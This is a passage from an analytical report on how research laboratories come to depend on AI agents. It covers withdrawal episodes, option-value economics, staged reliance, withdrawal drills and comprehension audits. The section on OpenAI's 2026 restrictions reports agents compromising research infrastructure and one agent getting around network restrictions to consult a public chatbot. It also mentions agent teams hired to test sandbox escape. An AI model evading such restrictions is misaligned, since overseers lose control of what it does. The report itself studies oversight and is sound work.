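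At Anthropic, models already make smaller choices about what to try. In April 2026 the company described agents that worked on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

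Anthropic has also tested whether its models choose better next steps than its researchers. It took 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unproductive direction. Each model saw only the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher's or the model's next step was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

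Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the test does not show that models generally choose better, as the company points out. With only 129 moments, chance could shift either percentage by about eight points either way. The judge could see the result of the person's choice but not of the model's, which nobody had tried. It may also have favoured suggestions that resembled its own. The improvement between models is more informative than the percentages themselves, since all the models faced the same kind of test.

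Although choosing the next step in an investigation is different from choosing what to investigate, small choices can add up to an agenda. A researcher who accepts an agent's suggested next step twenty times may end up with a dataset, a method and a follow-up question that she would not have chosen at the start. Anthropic still considers people better than Claude at deciding which problems matter, though it expects that this may change.

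### Projects that nobody tried

A laboratory can't tell from its own results whether its AI is failing to suggest good ideas, because a project that nobody started, unlike an unreliable experiment, leaves no data to re-examine.

A laboratory that pursues only the ideas an AI ranks highest cannot tell from its records whether the ranking was good, because it never tests the other ideas. Suppose the AI ranks 100 ideas, the laboratory pursues the first ten, and six succeed. If only 5% of the other 90 would have succeeded, the ranking was excellent. If 60% of them would have succeeded, the laboratory could have chosen ten ideas at random and done as well.

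A laboratory's records can make an AI's poor ranking of research topics look better over time. The chosen topics acquire data, tools and experienced people, so later projects on them succeed more often. If the AI then learns from the laboratory's past results, it will rank those topics even higher. Other laboratories provide a comparison only if they choose different topics, and they may be using the same models.

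A researcher who has read a plausible AI suggestion may never think of the alternative she would otherwise have proposed, so she may not notice that it is missing. Rejecting the suggestion also takes judgment, which fades without practice.

### Keeping other topics open

The simplest countermeasure is for researchers to write down their own ideas before they consult an AI. The order probably matters. In a 1991 experiment on design, David Jansson and Steven Smith found that engineers who had seen an example solution tended to copy its features, including its flaws. A written list also gives the laboratory a record of ideas it did not pursue. Writing the list takes perhaps half an hour per project, but it does not make the researchers' ideas more likely to be chosen when they are later compared with the AI's. If the AI ranks both sets of ideas and everyone follows the ranking, the agenda may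 hardly change.

Reserved funds guarantee that some other projects go ahead. Mabrok proposes that funders set aside a fixed percentage of their budgets for work that challenges the dominant approach. The urn gives a rough idea of what such a reserve can achieve. Suppose a laboratory sets aside a fraction ε of its projects and divides them equally between red and blue. Under proportional reinforcement, the chance that the next project is red becomes

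(1 − ε) × R/(R + B) + ε/2.

The two topics now drift back towards an even split, but slowly. The expected distance from an even split halves only when the total number of balls has grown by a factor of about 2^(1/ε), which is 32 for a reserve of 20% and 1,024 for a reserve of 10%. A small reserve would therefore take a very long time to restore the balance in a laboratory that has already concentrated on one topic.

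When reinforcement depends on the square of the number of balls, a reserve below 50% never restores the balance. The leading topic's long-run share is (1 + √(1 − 2ε))/2, which is about 89% with a reserve of 20%. The other topic keeps 11%, whereas without the reserve it would eventually get no new projects. That may be enough to keep some data, tools and experienced people available, so the laboratory can expand the topic later. A laboratory that wants more than this has to direct the whole reserve to neglected topics instead of dividing it equally.

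People should choose these projects without first asking a model which neglected topics look promising, or the reserve may follow the same ranking as the rest of the budget. Funders could also pay for new data. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* recommends incentives for work in data-poor areas. These would address the shift of effort that Hao and colleagues measured. Asking researchers to write down their ideas first would not address it, because a researcher can think of a project unaided and still drop it for lack of data.

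The available evidence suggests that using several models adds limited variety. For the same set of earlier papers, Chen and colleagues found an average similarity of 0.83 between ideas from two companies' models, compared with 0.72 between human ideas and one model's and 0.78 between human ideas and the other's. *IDEAFix* (2026) likewise reports that models from various providers tend towards similar solutions, mostly digital and technological ones. Assigning different topics to copies of one model may well add more variety than asking several models the same open question.

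To find out whether its AI overlooks good ideas, a laboratory has to try some that the AI ranked low. It could pick them at random, so that nobody's preferences affect the comparison, and give them the same time and resources as high-ranked ideas. If one in ten low-ranked ideas would succeed, 20 such projects have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. Most of the 20 would probably fail, but they would show the laboratory how low-ranked ideas perform. To limit the expense, it could start with small pilot studies, provided it doesn't let the same AI decide which ones continue.

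## What happens when AI access is withdrawn

So far, the exit cost has been an assumed number. The closest thing to a measurement comes from cases where people had to work without an AI system they had been using. What can be learned from each case depends on whether they lost one model, one supplier or AI altogether.

### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training. Containers are isolated environments where a model can run code. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then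 decided job by job what could resume.

Computing for reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new environment. OpenAI also halted this training for two weeks for the latest models it intended to release. Some experiments with Astra-class models continued, but until August 6 most of their computing went to testing the new safety and security measures. OpenAI writes that the stricter standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure.

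Astra-class computing for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% after the new rules of August 7, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI reports that these models' computing rose by 17.2%, which implies that they had been using almost three times as much as the Astra class. The total therefore fell by only about 2%.

The shift is weak evidence of whether researchers could do without AI assistance. The figures cover the models that researchers were training and experimenting on, not the assistants that helped them do that work.

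Other figures from OpenAI suggest that assistance continued on a large scale. It counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, when the restrictions were in force. The number of experiments per active experimenter was higher in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

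Some work couldn't be done with another model, such as research on how Astra itself behaves. Many Astra jobs stayed on hold until teams had moved them to more secure environments. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work.

### The eleven-day pause in September

On September 20, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's network restrictions and consulted a public chatbot. In response, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause has ended. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that on October 1 it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference", meaning the use of its frontier models inside the company. OpenAI announced this on October 23, according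 to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

This pause covered internal use as well as training, so it came closer than the August rules to taking AI assistance away from researchers, though they still had some. To test its strengthened defences, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the research environments, and it fixed the flaws they found before training resumed. Researchers guided these agents with code and hints, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). Agents therefore did some of the work needed to end the pause on their use.

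A small incident suggests the same thing. On September 25, five days into the pause, OpenAI's coding agent Codex went down. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at the company, wrote that he had thought the problem was his plane's bad wifi, according to 新智元's *OpenAI黑色星期五！Codex全面宕机，硅谷码农提前“过节”* (2026). He had apparently been trying to use Codex, perhaps with a model that the pause didn't cover.

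The September incident ended at least one piece of research. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI said it would not put the model involved back into training and planned to start a new run instead. Press accounts of the pause don't report how many working hours were lost, or whether researchers switched to weaker models, worked unaided or postponed their projects until October.

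### Outages and suspended models

The Codex outage of September 25 affected the website, the command-line tool, the plug-ins and the service that other companies' software connects to. It lasted 68 minutes, counted from an early complaint to OpenAI's announcement that everything was working again. 新智元 reports that Yuchen Jin of the software company Databricks had four long tasks running when it began, and that he gave up and went to the gym.

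Waiting was sensible, because taking over four half-finished tasks by hand, or setting them up again with another supplier's agent, could easily have taken longer than the outage. His decision shows that waiting an hour was less disruptive than switching, as it would be with almost any tool, but not whether he could have done the tasks himself.

*AIDA* (2026) collects 5,868 such incidents across 30 providers. It compares their timing with public records from Ethereum, a blockchain on which people run automated trading programs. During AI outages, the creation of new trading code stalled, while programs already in use kept trading.

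A laboratory would probably see the same pattern. A data filter that an agent wrote last month keeps running when the agent is unavailable, so an outage mainly interrupts new work. Nobody at the laboratory understands the filter, but this comprehension debt stays hidden unless the filter fails or needs changing during the outage.

When a supplier withdraws a single model, customers may not need to change tools. During the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, could still run on other Claude models. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the suspension as a natural experiment, comparing public pull requests from periods when Fable 5 was and wasn't available.

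This comparison can show how much users depended on Fable 5 but not how much they depended on AI, because the affected group consists of pull requests that name Claude as a co-author. If a developer responded to the suspension by writing code by hand or moving to a rival's agent, her work would disappear from that group and look like lost output. The comparison therefore can't distinguish developers who showed they could work without AI from those who showed only that they could change suppliers.

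People may also not know what they use AI for until they lose access to it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) had knowledge workers keep diaries while they went without language models. Its premise is that users see the real extent of a technology when it breaks down, and it identifies gaps in work practices that appeared during the withdrawal. A laboratory could use such diaries to decide which tasks to examine, even if the withdrawal was too short to show how well people can relearn them.

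### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns, and access returned in late April. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only four months earlier, so programmers had had little time to lose skills, and nobody had trained with it for years. It also did far less than today's agents. The ban is therefore a case of early dependence and a poor guide to what a laboratory would lose now.

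Economists compared programmers' activity on the code-hosting site GitHub in Italy and in neighbouring or similar countries. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found a large but brief fall in output. Its replacement, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covered many more users and found no overall fall. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed programmers for longer and found a modest fall.

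| Analysis | Programmers | Period | Effect on output in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Days around the start of the ban | About 50% lower for two business days, then recovery |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Four working days before and four after | No significant overall change |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | 6.4% lower |

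The 2023 paper reported a quick recovery, but the 2024 paper that replaced it did not find the initial fall. The 2024 paper measures whether a programmer did any productive work on GitHub on a given day, which happened on about 23% of days. It estimates that the ban raised this share by 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.9 to a rise of 2.1. Even the lower end is a relative fall of only about 4%, far less than 50%.

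The longer study and the 2024 paper also disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days of the ban, and that project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect then shrank. One possible explanation for the initial increase is that ChatGPT had been giving them code whose faults they couldn't recognize. Bonabi and colleagues found instead that access to ChatGPT raised productivity most among the less experienced.

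Both findings could be right if beginners coped well for a few days and then ran into problems they would have taken to ChatGPT. But the papers also use different comparison countries and output measures, and either difference could explain the conflict.

Bonabi and colleagues found that programmers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4% when they lost ChatGPT. They interpret this as programmers acquiring fewer skills, but Anthropic's trial with an unfamiliar Python library suggests that someone can publish code in a new language without understanding it. When access returned, reviews, discussions and problem reports rose by 9.6%. At OpenAI, by contrast, researchers ask one another for help less often as they use agents more. A chatbot that helps someone write a better question may affect collaboration differently from an agent that makes the question unnecessary.

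Programmers in Italy could still use GitHub's coding assistant, which ran on OpenAI's technology, and newly released chatbots from Anthropic and Google. Google searches for software that disguises a user's location jumped after the ban, as did use of Tor, a network that also hides location. Bonabi and colleagues argue that such workarounds hardly affected their estimates. The ban removed only one product, and Kreitmeir and Raschky state that they did not estimate the effect of losing every AI coding tool.

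### Programmers who would not give up AI

In early 2025, a METR trial found that experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, so they lost access one task at a time. METR began repeating the trial with newer tools in August 2025.

METR (2026) has data from 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial, on more than 800 tasks. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) reports, more dramatically, that METR could not repeat the trial because programmers refused to take part. A larger share of programmers than before said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without AI, but METR doesn't give the number. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want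 to risk having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that METR required to be done without AI.

Programmers held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most, so the trial probably underestimated AI's benefit. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, seven of them take nine hours each and the other three take two hours each. AI reduces her total from 100 hours to 69, a saving of 31%. If she submits only the first seven, the trial measures a reduction from 70 hours to 63, a saving of 10%.

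METR estimated that AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning programmers (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% shorter to 9% longer), but it considers these figures unreliable. If the 18% estimate is right, a returning programmer who lost AI would need about 22% more time for the kind of task she was willing to submit. The slowdown would presumably be larger for the tasks she withheld.

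Refusing to work without AI is not in itself evidence of lock-in. A programmer may be able to work by hand but prefer the faster method, in which case V(A) is greater than V(H). She may have formed a habit and find unaided work unpleasant for a week before getting used to it again. Or she may have lost so much skill that returning to unaided work would take too long, even if she came to distrust the AI. One participant compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The comparison describes how unaided work feels, but it doesn't show whether the participant could still do it.

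METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it believes contributed to the refusals. In a future trial, researchers could learn more about such refusals by randomly offering programmers different rates to work without AI and recording which rates they accept. A programmer might demand a high rate because of a strong preference for AI or because of lost skill, so the researchers would also have to observe how those who accept then work. Programmers with only a strong preference would perform well from the first day, whereas those who had lost skill would start badly and improve slowly, if at all.

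### Why short withdrawals mislead

None of these interruptions lasted more than about a month, and most were much shorter. People who expect the AI to return postpone the work it does best and spend the time reading, in meetings or at the gym. If they catch up afterwards, little output is lost, and a manager may conclude that the organization could easily do without AI. But the output lost per day can also overstate the daily loss from giving up AI permanently, because people don't reorganize a team or relearn a skill for a short interruption.

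A short withdrawal also can't show how long restoration takes, because a team that expects its agents back soon has no reason to start relearning.

Laboratory experiments that remove AI after a single session are also weak evidence of lost skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading comprehension problems, about half of them with AI at first. On the last three problems, which everyone did unaided, the people who had used AI solved 76% and the others 89%. Those who had used AI also skipped more problems. People are unlikely to lose reading skills in one session, so the difference probably reflects reduced effort, which may also explain why the Polish doctors found fewer growths without their AI.

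*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm. Participants looked for the root cause of a problem, some with an AI assistant, and then answered questions without it. Earlier AI use did not lower any group's scores, and participants with less education did slightly better if they had used it. But the questions were about the same task, so those who had used AI could draw on what it had helped them find. The reading experiment gave people new problems, which is closer to what a laboratory would face if it lost its agents.

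### An experiment that could measure restoration

To measure restoration time, a laboratory would have to remove AI for long enough to see people recover. Suppose that a team with AI produces 100 units of work a month. Without AI, its monthly output after t months might follow

Q(t) = Q∞ − (Q∞ − Q₀)e^(−t/τ),

where Q₀ is the rate on the first day, Q∞ is the rate the team eventually reaches, and τ sets how quickly it gets there. With Q₀ = 20, Q∞ = 40 and τ = 3 months, the team works at a rate of 20 at first, 21.5 after a week, 33 after three months and 37 after six.

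A one-week trial would miss almost all of this recovery. Ordinary variation between weeks could easily hide a rise of 1.5 units, so the team would look the same as one that will never get above 20. Over the whole recovery, the team produces 60 units less than if it had worked at its restored rate from the start, as given by (Q∞ − Q₀)τ. That shortfall is part of the exit cost S. The gap between 40 and 100 remains after recovery, so it belongs in the comparison of V(H) with V(A).

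The laboratory would randomly choose some teams to work without any AI for at least six months and let similar teams keep it. It should assign whole teams, because a programmer without AI could otherwise pass her work to a colleague who has it. It would also have to check compliance, since many participants in Anthropic's pilot studies used AI when they weren't supposed to. It would count finished work and also plant faults in data and code to see whether the teams notice them, because a team could appear to recover by working faster and checking less.

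The laboratory could separate some of the sources of lock-in by choosing which teams to study. If people who had worked for years before agents were available recovered quickly and newer colleagues didn't, the newer ones had probably never acquired the skill. To measure the effect of comprehension debt, the laboratory could randomly assign some teams a program that the people who wrote it can explain, and others an agent-written program of similar size and purpose that nobody has read. If the second group had a lower Q₀ or took longer to recover, the difference would be the effect of the unread code.

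Teams in such an experiment would lose a lot of output. If AI multiplies output by four and the teams did not recover, each would lose four and a half months of its normal output in six months. METR proposes shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, which would make refusals less of a problem but would end before people had recovered. A withdrawal drill would also end too early to show recovery, but it can show whether a team copes in the first few days.

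Even a six-month experiment would probably underestimate how hard it would be for the whole laboratory to stop using AI. The teams chosen to go without it could still get advice from experienced colleagues elsewhere in the building, who would have time to help because they still had their agents. If everyone lost AI at once, all the teams would need the same few experts at the same time.

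## What an organization can arrange in advance, and what it cannot

An organization that loses its AI agents without warning learns how hard it is to do without them when it can do little to make that easier. It can prepare earlier by relying less on AI or by keeping people ready to take over, but either choice reduces its output now to preserve an exit it may never use. In the 1970s, economists studying decisions about forests and roads worked out how to value such an exit.

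### What an affordable exit is worth

Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974) and Henry (*Investment decisions under uncertainty*, 1974) studied irreversible decisions. Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that a planner who replaces each uncertain future benefit with its average will approve too many irreversible projects. This is true even if she doesn't mind risk, because the averages leave out what she could learn by waiting.

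Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the argument with a piece of land that a planner can develop this year or next. Development is permanent, and next year she will know how much it is worth. If she leaves the land alone this year, her option value is

E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]},

where B(1) is next year's benefit from developed land, B(0) is the benefit from undeveloped land, and E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is her average result if she decides after learning the benefits, and the second is the best she can expect if she decides beforehand. The difference is never negative, since she can always ignore what she has learned.

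A laboratory faces a similar choice when it decides how far to rely on agents. Suppose it gains 10 a year from full reliance, which costs 40 to leave, or 6 in the first year from partial reliance, which costs 5 to leave. After a year, the laboratory learns whether the agents' work is trustworthy. With probability q the work is not trustworthy, so the gains end and the laboratory has to leave. Otherwise, the laboratory relies fully on the agents in the second year, whatever it did in the first, and gains 10.

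| | First year | Second year if the AI is sound | Second year if it is not | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reliance | 10 | 10 | −40 | 20 − 50q |
| Partial reliance | 6 | 10 | −5 | 16 − 15q |

Partial reliance is better when 35q is more than 4, or when q exceeds about 11%. If q is 5%, full reliance is better, at 17.5 versus 15.25. If q is 20%, partial reliance is better, at 13 versus 10.

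The result changes if the laboratory learns nothing in the first year. Suppose q is 20% and nobody notices the bad work, which then does 50 units of damage in the second year. Without any warning, the laboratory does best to carry on, because the second year has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, while leaving would mean a loss of at least 5. Full reliance is now worth 8 and partial reliance only 4, because the laboratory never finds a reason to use the low-loss exit that is still available.

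By the formula, the chance to learn is worth 9 to the partly reliant laboratory and only 2 to the fully reliant one, because leaving would cost the latter almost as much as the damage. Fisher likewise argues that postponing a decision about land has value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. A laboratory that pays to keep its exit cheap therefore also has to pay people to look for faults.

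Sometimes the only way to learn is to go ahead. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of an oil company that has to drill off the Californian coast to find out whether there is any oil. They agree that this strengthens the case for some development. They think such cases are less common with environmental damage, which scientists can usually study without developing the land.

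A laboratory discovers some of its agents' weaknesses by relying on them, but it can also test them on old experiments with known faults and discard the results. Partial reliance is less attractive if it reveals less than full reliance. In the example with q at 20%, partial reliance has to reveal the fault at least two thirds of the time to be better than full reliance that always reveals it. Full reliance could instead reveal less than partial reliance, since fewer people would be checking.

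The 1974 results covered all-or-nothing choices, or benefits that rise in proportion to the investment, whereas an organization can rely on AI to any degree. Later economists found many apparent exceptions when the choice is one of degree. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that most of these are not real exceptions and that the case for flexibility holds widely. Flexibility is still only one consideration to weigh against others. Fisher and Hanemann stress that the original argument never implied that people should avoid every irreversible step.

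The laboratory could also keep full reliance and prepare in advance to lower the exit cost. If preparation cut that cost from 40 to 15, full reliance would be worth 20 − 25q, and partial reliance would be better only if q exceeded 40%. With q at 20%, full reliance would be worth 15 instead of 10. Partial reliance is worth 13, so the preparation would be worthwhile if it cost less than 2.

### Relying on AI in stages

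A laboratory can move from partial to full reliance in stages and set a condition for each. The conditions in this example are illustrative, and those from earlier stages still apply in later ones.

| Stage | What agents do | Condition for starting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft code and analysis that a person checks | Someone on the team has done the same work unaided |
| 2 | Carry out whole tasks whose results stay within the team | Staff without AI find 80% of the faults planted in a sample |
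| 3 | Produce results that other teams build on | The team has kept its essential work going through a week without AI |
| 4 | Produce results that go into training new models | The laboratory has tested its restoration time and set aside money for exit |

Most of these conditions concern people. A laboratory that promotes its agents whenever they perform better will reach stage 4 based only on the agents' record, and its staff will practise less at each step. Managers also need to set the conditions before they see the gains. Once an agent has saved a team three months, a manager will be tempted to judge the team good enough at finding faults.

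A team that no longer meets the conditions should move back. If it found 85% of planted faults last year and finds 60% this year, it returns to stage 1 for that kind of work until it improves. A new model is another reason to repeat the test, because staff who have learned to recognize the old model's mistakes may miss the new one's.

This is easier for an organization that is just starting than for Anthropic, where AI already does large portions of most research tasks. A laboratory in Anthropic's position could sort its existing work into stages and start with whatever feeds into training, since mistakes there are the hardest to undo.

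### Drills, restoration tests and an exit budget

In a withdrawal drill, a laboratory cuts one team off from every AI model for a week, including the chatbots on people's phones. An observer from another team notes which jobs stop and which planted faults the team misses. Afterwards, the team separates the work that could have waited from the work that couldn't, and the next drill concentrates on the work that couldn't. The laboratory can announce the first drill, but it should give little notice of later ones, or people will have their agents finish everything urgent the day before.

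Park and colleagues recommend "fire drills" to maintain ability, comparing them to military training with degraded equipment. Their simulation suggests that short drills would maintain very little. With a highly capable AI that never failed, average human capability settled at 0.127 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.16 when the AI failed in 5% of periods, and to 0.346 when it failed in 25%. A drill lasting one week a year would cover only about 2% of the time. If the model is even roughly right, an annual drill is useful for finding weaknesses, but a laboratory that wants to preserve skill also needs regular unaided work.

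A restoration test lasts longer, because the laboratory has to let people recover. It can limit the expense by testing one function at a time, such as the scripts that score new models. In the recovery curve used earlier for a team without AI, the time needed to reach an output of Q is

t = τ ln[(Q∞ − Q₀)/(Q∞ − Q)].

With Q₀ = 20, Q∞ = 40 and τ = 3 months, the team needs 4.2 months to reach 35. That is too long if the laboratory can manage for only three months with this function below 35. Enough practice to start at 30 would cut the time to 2.1 months. The laboratory should repeat the test with different people, since the first group will remember what it relearned. It should also repeat the test after important staff leave.

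The exit budget covers what money can buy, such as hiring, training and rewriting code. It should also list the people who would lead the return to human work, because a laboratory can't hire them in an emergency. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires financial firms to have tested plans for leaving the suppliers of computing services that support their critical functions. Those plans rely on another supplier, or the firm itself, being able to provide the service, whereas a laboratory would need a plan for the case in which no AI system is acceptable.

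Managers will be tempted to spend the exit reserve in a difficult year. US nuclear regulators deal with the same temptation by requiring the owner of a running reactor to guarantee the money for dismantling it later. A laboratory could keep its exit reserve outside the research budget and charge each project for the exit cost it adds. If a project adds 2 units to that cost and the laboratory puts the chance of having to leave at 10% a year, the charge is 0.2 units a year. The project's manager then has a reason to make leaving cheaper by writing documentation or keeping the specialist needed for it.

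### How a comprehension audit works

Drills show whether people can work without AI, but not whether they understand what the AI has already produced. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed testing this with comprehension audits, in which the people responsible for a piece of research explain it to independent auditors without AI help.

The auditors would work inside the laboratory for months, with access to its code, experiments and release plans. They would audit "contributions", pieces of work that change the organization's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment or a new training recipe. A contribution may consist of hundreds of agent runs, and whoever directed the work and accepted the results would be accountable for all of it.

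The auditors choose some contributions at random, to track trends, and others because they are important or show warning signs, such as fewer human comments on code. They prepare without telling the contributors, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to learn the work from scratch.

If a fraction p of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n randomly chosen ones all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a chance d of finding at least one failure, the auditors need

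n = ln(1 − d)/ln(1 − p)

audits, rounded up. With p = 25% and d = 99%, this gives 17, which Bodkin and colleagues consider a modest budget for a quarter. (Sixteen audits fall just short of 99%.) If only 5% of contributions would fail, the auditors need 90, so at low failure rates they have to rely more on warning signs.

The formula doesn't depend on the total number of contributions, so a laboratory whose agents double its output needs no more audits than before to detect a general loss of understanding. But the audits are a poor way to find one dangerous contribution. If a laboratory makes 1,000 contributions a quarter and its auditors pick 17 at random, each contribution has a 1.7% chance of being audited. Even if all 17 pass, the result is still statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 16%.

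The formula assumes that failures are independent and that auditors recognize every one. If auditors recognize only 60% of failures, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 15%, and the number of audits needed rises from 17 to 29. If failures are concentrated in a few teams, the auditors have to choose work to audit from across the organization.

The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and lasts perhaps ninety minutes. Contributors may use AI to find and display files but not to analyse them or produce answers. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails. They want to know what people understood when they approved the work, so contributors have to say if they learned something after the approval.

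For every question about the design, the code's behaviour or the research process, at least one contributor has to be able to answer in depth. The team only has to know the findings and their analysis well and show that it took care with them. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows.

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important parts, or gaps left by someone's recent departure, and sets a deadline for closing them. A single critical gap results in a fail. The laboratory then has to halt the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has caught up. It therefore needs a record of which systems depend on which contributions. After repeated fails, the responsible unit loses its authority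 to release anything and has to withdraw the affected releases.

A team that doesn't meet the auditors in time faces the same restrictions as one that fails. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions usually stay in place while it decides. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that when an expert leaves, the remaining staff should have two months to regain an understanding of an important system if they want to keep extending it.

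An audit tests a team's understanding and doesn't certify that the research is right. Errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures, although the auditors should point them out. In one invented example, a team takes a shortcut to meet a deadline and still passes, because it can explain the system and the work it put off. A laboratory would therefore still need to replicate important results.

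### Objections to the audits

Nobody has tried these audits at an AI laboratory, and Bodkin and colleagues admit that the grading rules are immature. They propose a pilot of 22 audits in which failures would have no binding consequences. If one contribution in ten would fail an audit, the pilot would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. It would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of laboratory staff time, not counting training and access to systems.

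If the pilot found no gaps, that could mean that staff understand their work or that the audit is bad at detecting when they don't. Bodkin and colleagues accept that their pilot could not show which. A laboratory could test the audit by adding a few control cases, in which a team defends agent-written work that it has deliberately not read. If the auditors passed those teams too, the method wouldn't work.

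One objection is that AI research is too poorly understood for anyone to meet the standard. But the standard covers only what researchers could explain before agents did the work, which excludes the inner workings of models. This answers the objection well for code and experimental design. It is less convincing when a result depends on a model's unexplained behaviour, because a team can then describe every step and still not know whether the conclusion will hold.

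Teams might also cram for the meeting or secretly use AI during it. Short notice, unplanned follow-up questions and the auditors' freedom to fail evasive answers should make both difficult. The rules also forbid managers to punish individuals for a failure, which reduces the incentive to cheat. But a failed audit can hold up a product, and colleagues will still know whose answers caused the delay. Bodkin and colleagues cite the same protections in reply to the worry about scapegoats, and add that the whole team shares responsibility.

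Auditors could be too lenient or too shallow, especially if they depend on the laboratory for income or access. The proposed safeguards are expert auditors with deep access, a separate review board and, ideally, a legal requirement under which laboratories cannot choose their own auditors. For now, few organizations are qualified to do audits, few laboratories exist to hire them, and access is mostly voluntary. Bodkin and colleagues concede that auditors may therefore be unwilling to report failures.

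The most basic objection is that AI could review the work instead. They answer that nobody has shown AI review to be adequate, so people should keep understanding the work until someone does. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to remove people, which seems right as long as the reviewing models may share the faults of the models they review. The argument would be weaker if independent tests repeatedly showed that AI reviewers catch nearly all the errors people catch, as well as errors people miss.

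They also expect audits to help indirectly. In a 1996 experiment they cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. If researchers react the same way, even the prospect of an audit would lead them to read more of their agents' work.

### Reading speed and the price of unaided work

All these measures use human time, which does not become more plentiful as AI improves. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck, and explains this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share f of the work m times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

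1/[(1 − f) + f/m].

Suppose people need a fifth of the original working time to understand each result. If AI does everything else four times faster, the laboratory works 2.5 times faster overall. If AI does the rest 100 times faster, the laboratory works only 4.8 times faster, and the overall speedup can never exceed 5. Letting AI take over the last fifth as well would raise the speedup from 2.5 to 4 in the first case and from 4.8 to 100 in the second. Skipping human understanding therefore becomes more tempting as the models improve.

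A laboratory can raise this limit by deciding what people need to read. If people read only the most important results, and understanding them took 2% of the original time instead of 20%, the limit would rise from 5 to 50. But someone has to decide which results are important, and a mistake could leave the most harmful work unread.

The loss from unaided practice grows in a different way. If AI multiplies output by m, a laboratory that spends a share u of its working time unaided loses u(1 − 1/m) of its output. Working unaided one day in five reduced output by 15% in the earlier example, where m was 4, and reduces it by 19.8% when m is 100. The percentage rises by less than five points, but the output lost on each unaided day rises from three days' worth of human work to 99.

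The fallback also becomes less useful for keeping research going as m grows. People who return to their old pace produce a quarter of the laboratory's normal output when m is 4 and a hundredth when m is 100. When m is that high, a laboratory would keep human skill mainly to judge the AI's work and decide when to stop using it.

### Why rivals make caution expensive

A laboratory might accept these drawbacks if it had no rivals, but a rival may not wait. In the earlier example with q at 20%, partial reliance is worth 13 and full reliance 10. The table extends this example to two competing laboratories, A and B. If one relies fully while the other relies partially, its lead takes 5 units from its rival. The table lists A's result first.

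| | B relies partly | B relies fully |
|---|---|---|
| A relies partly | 13, 13 | 8, 15 |
| A relies fully | 15, 8 | 10, 10 |

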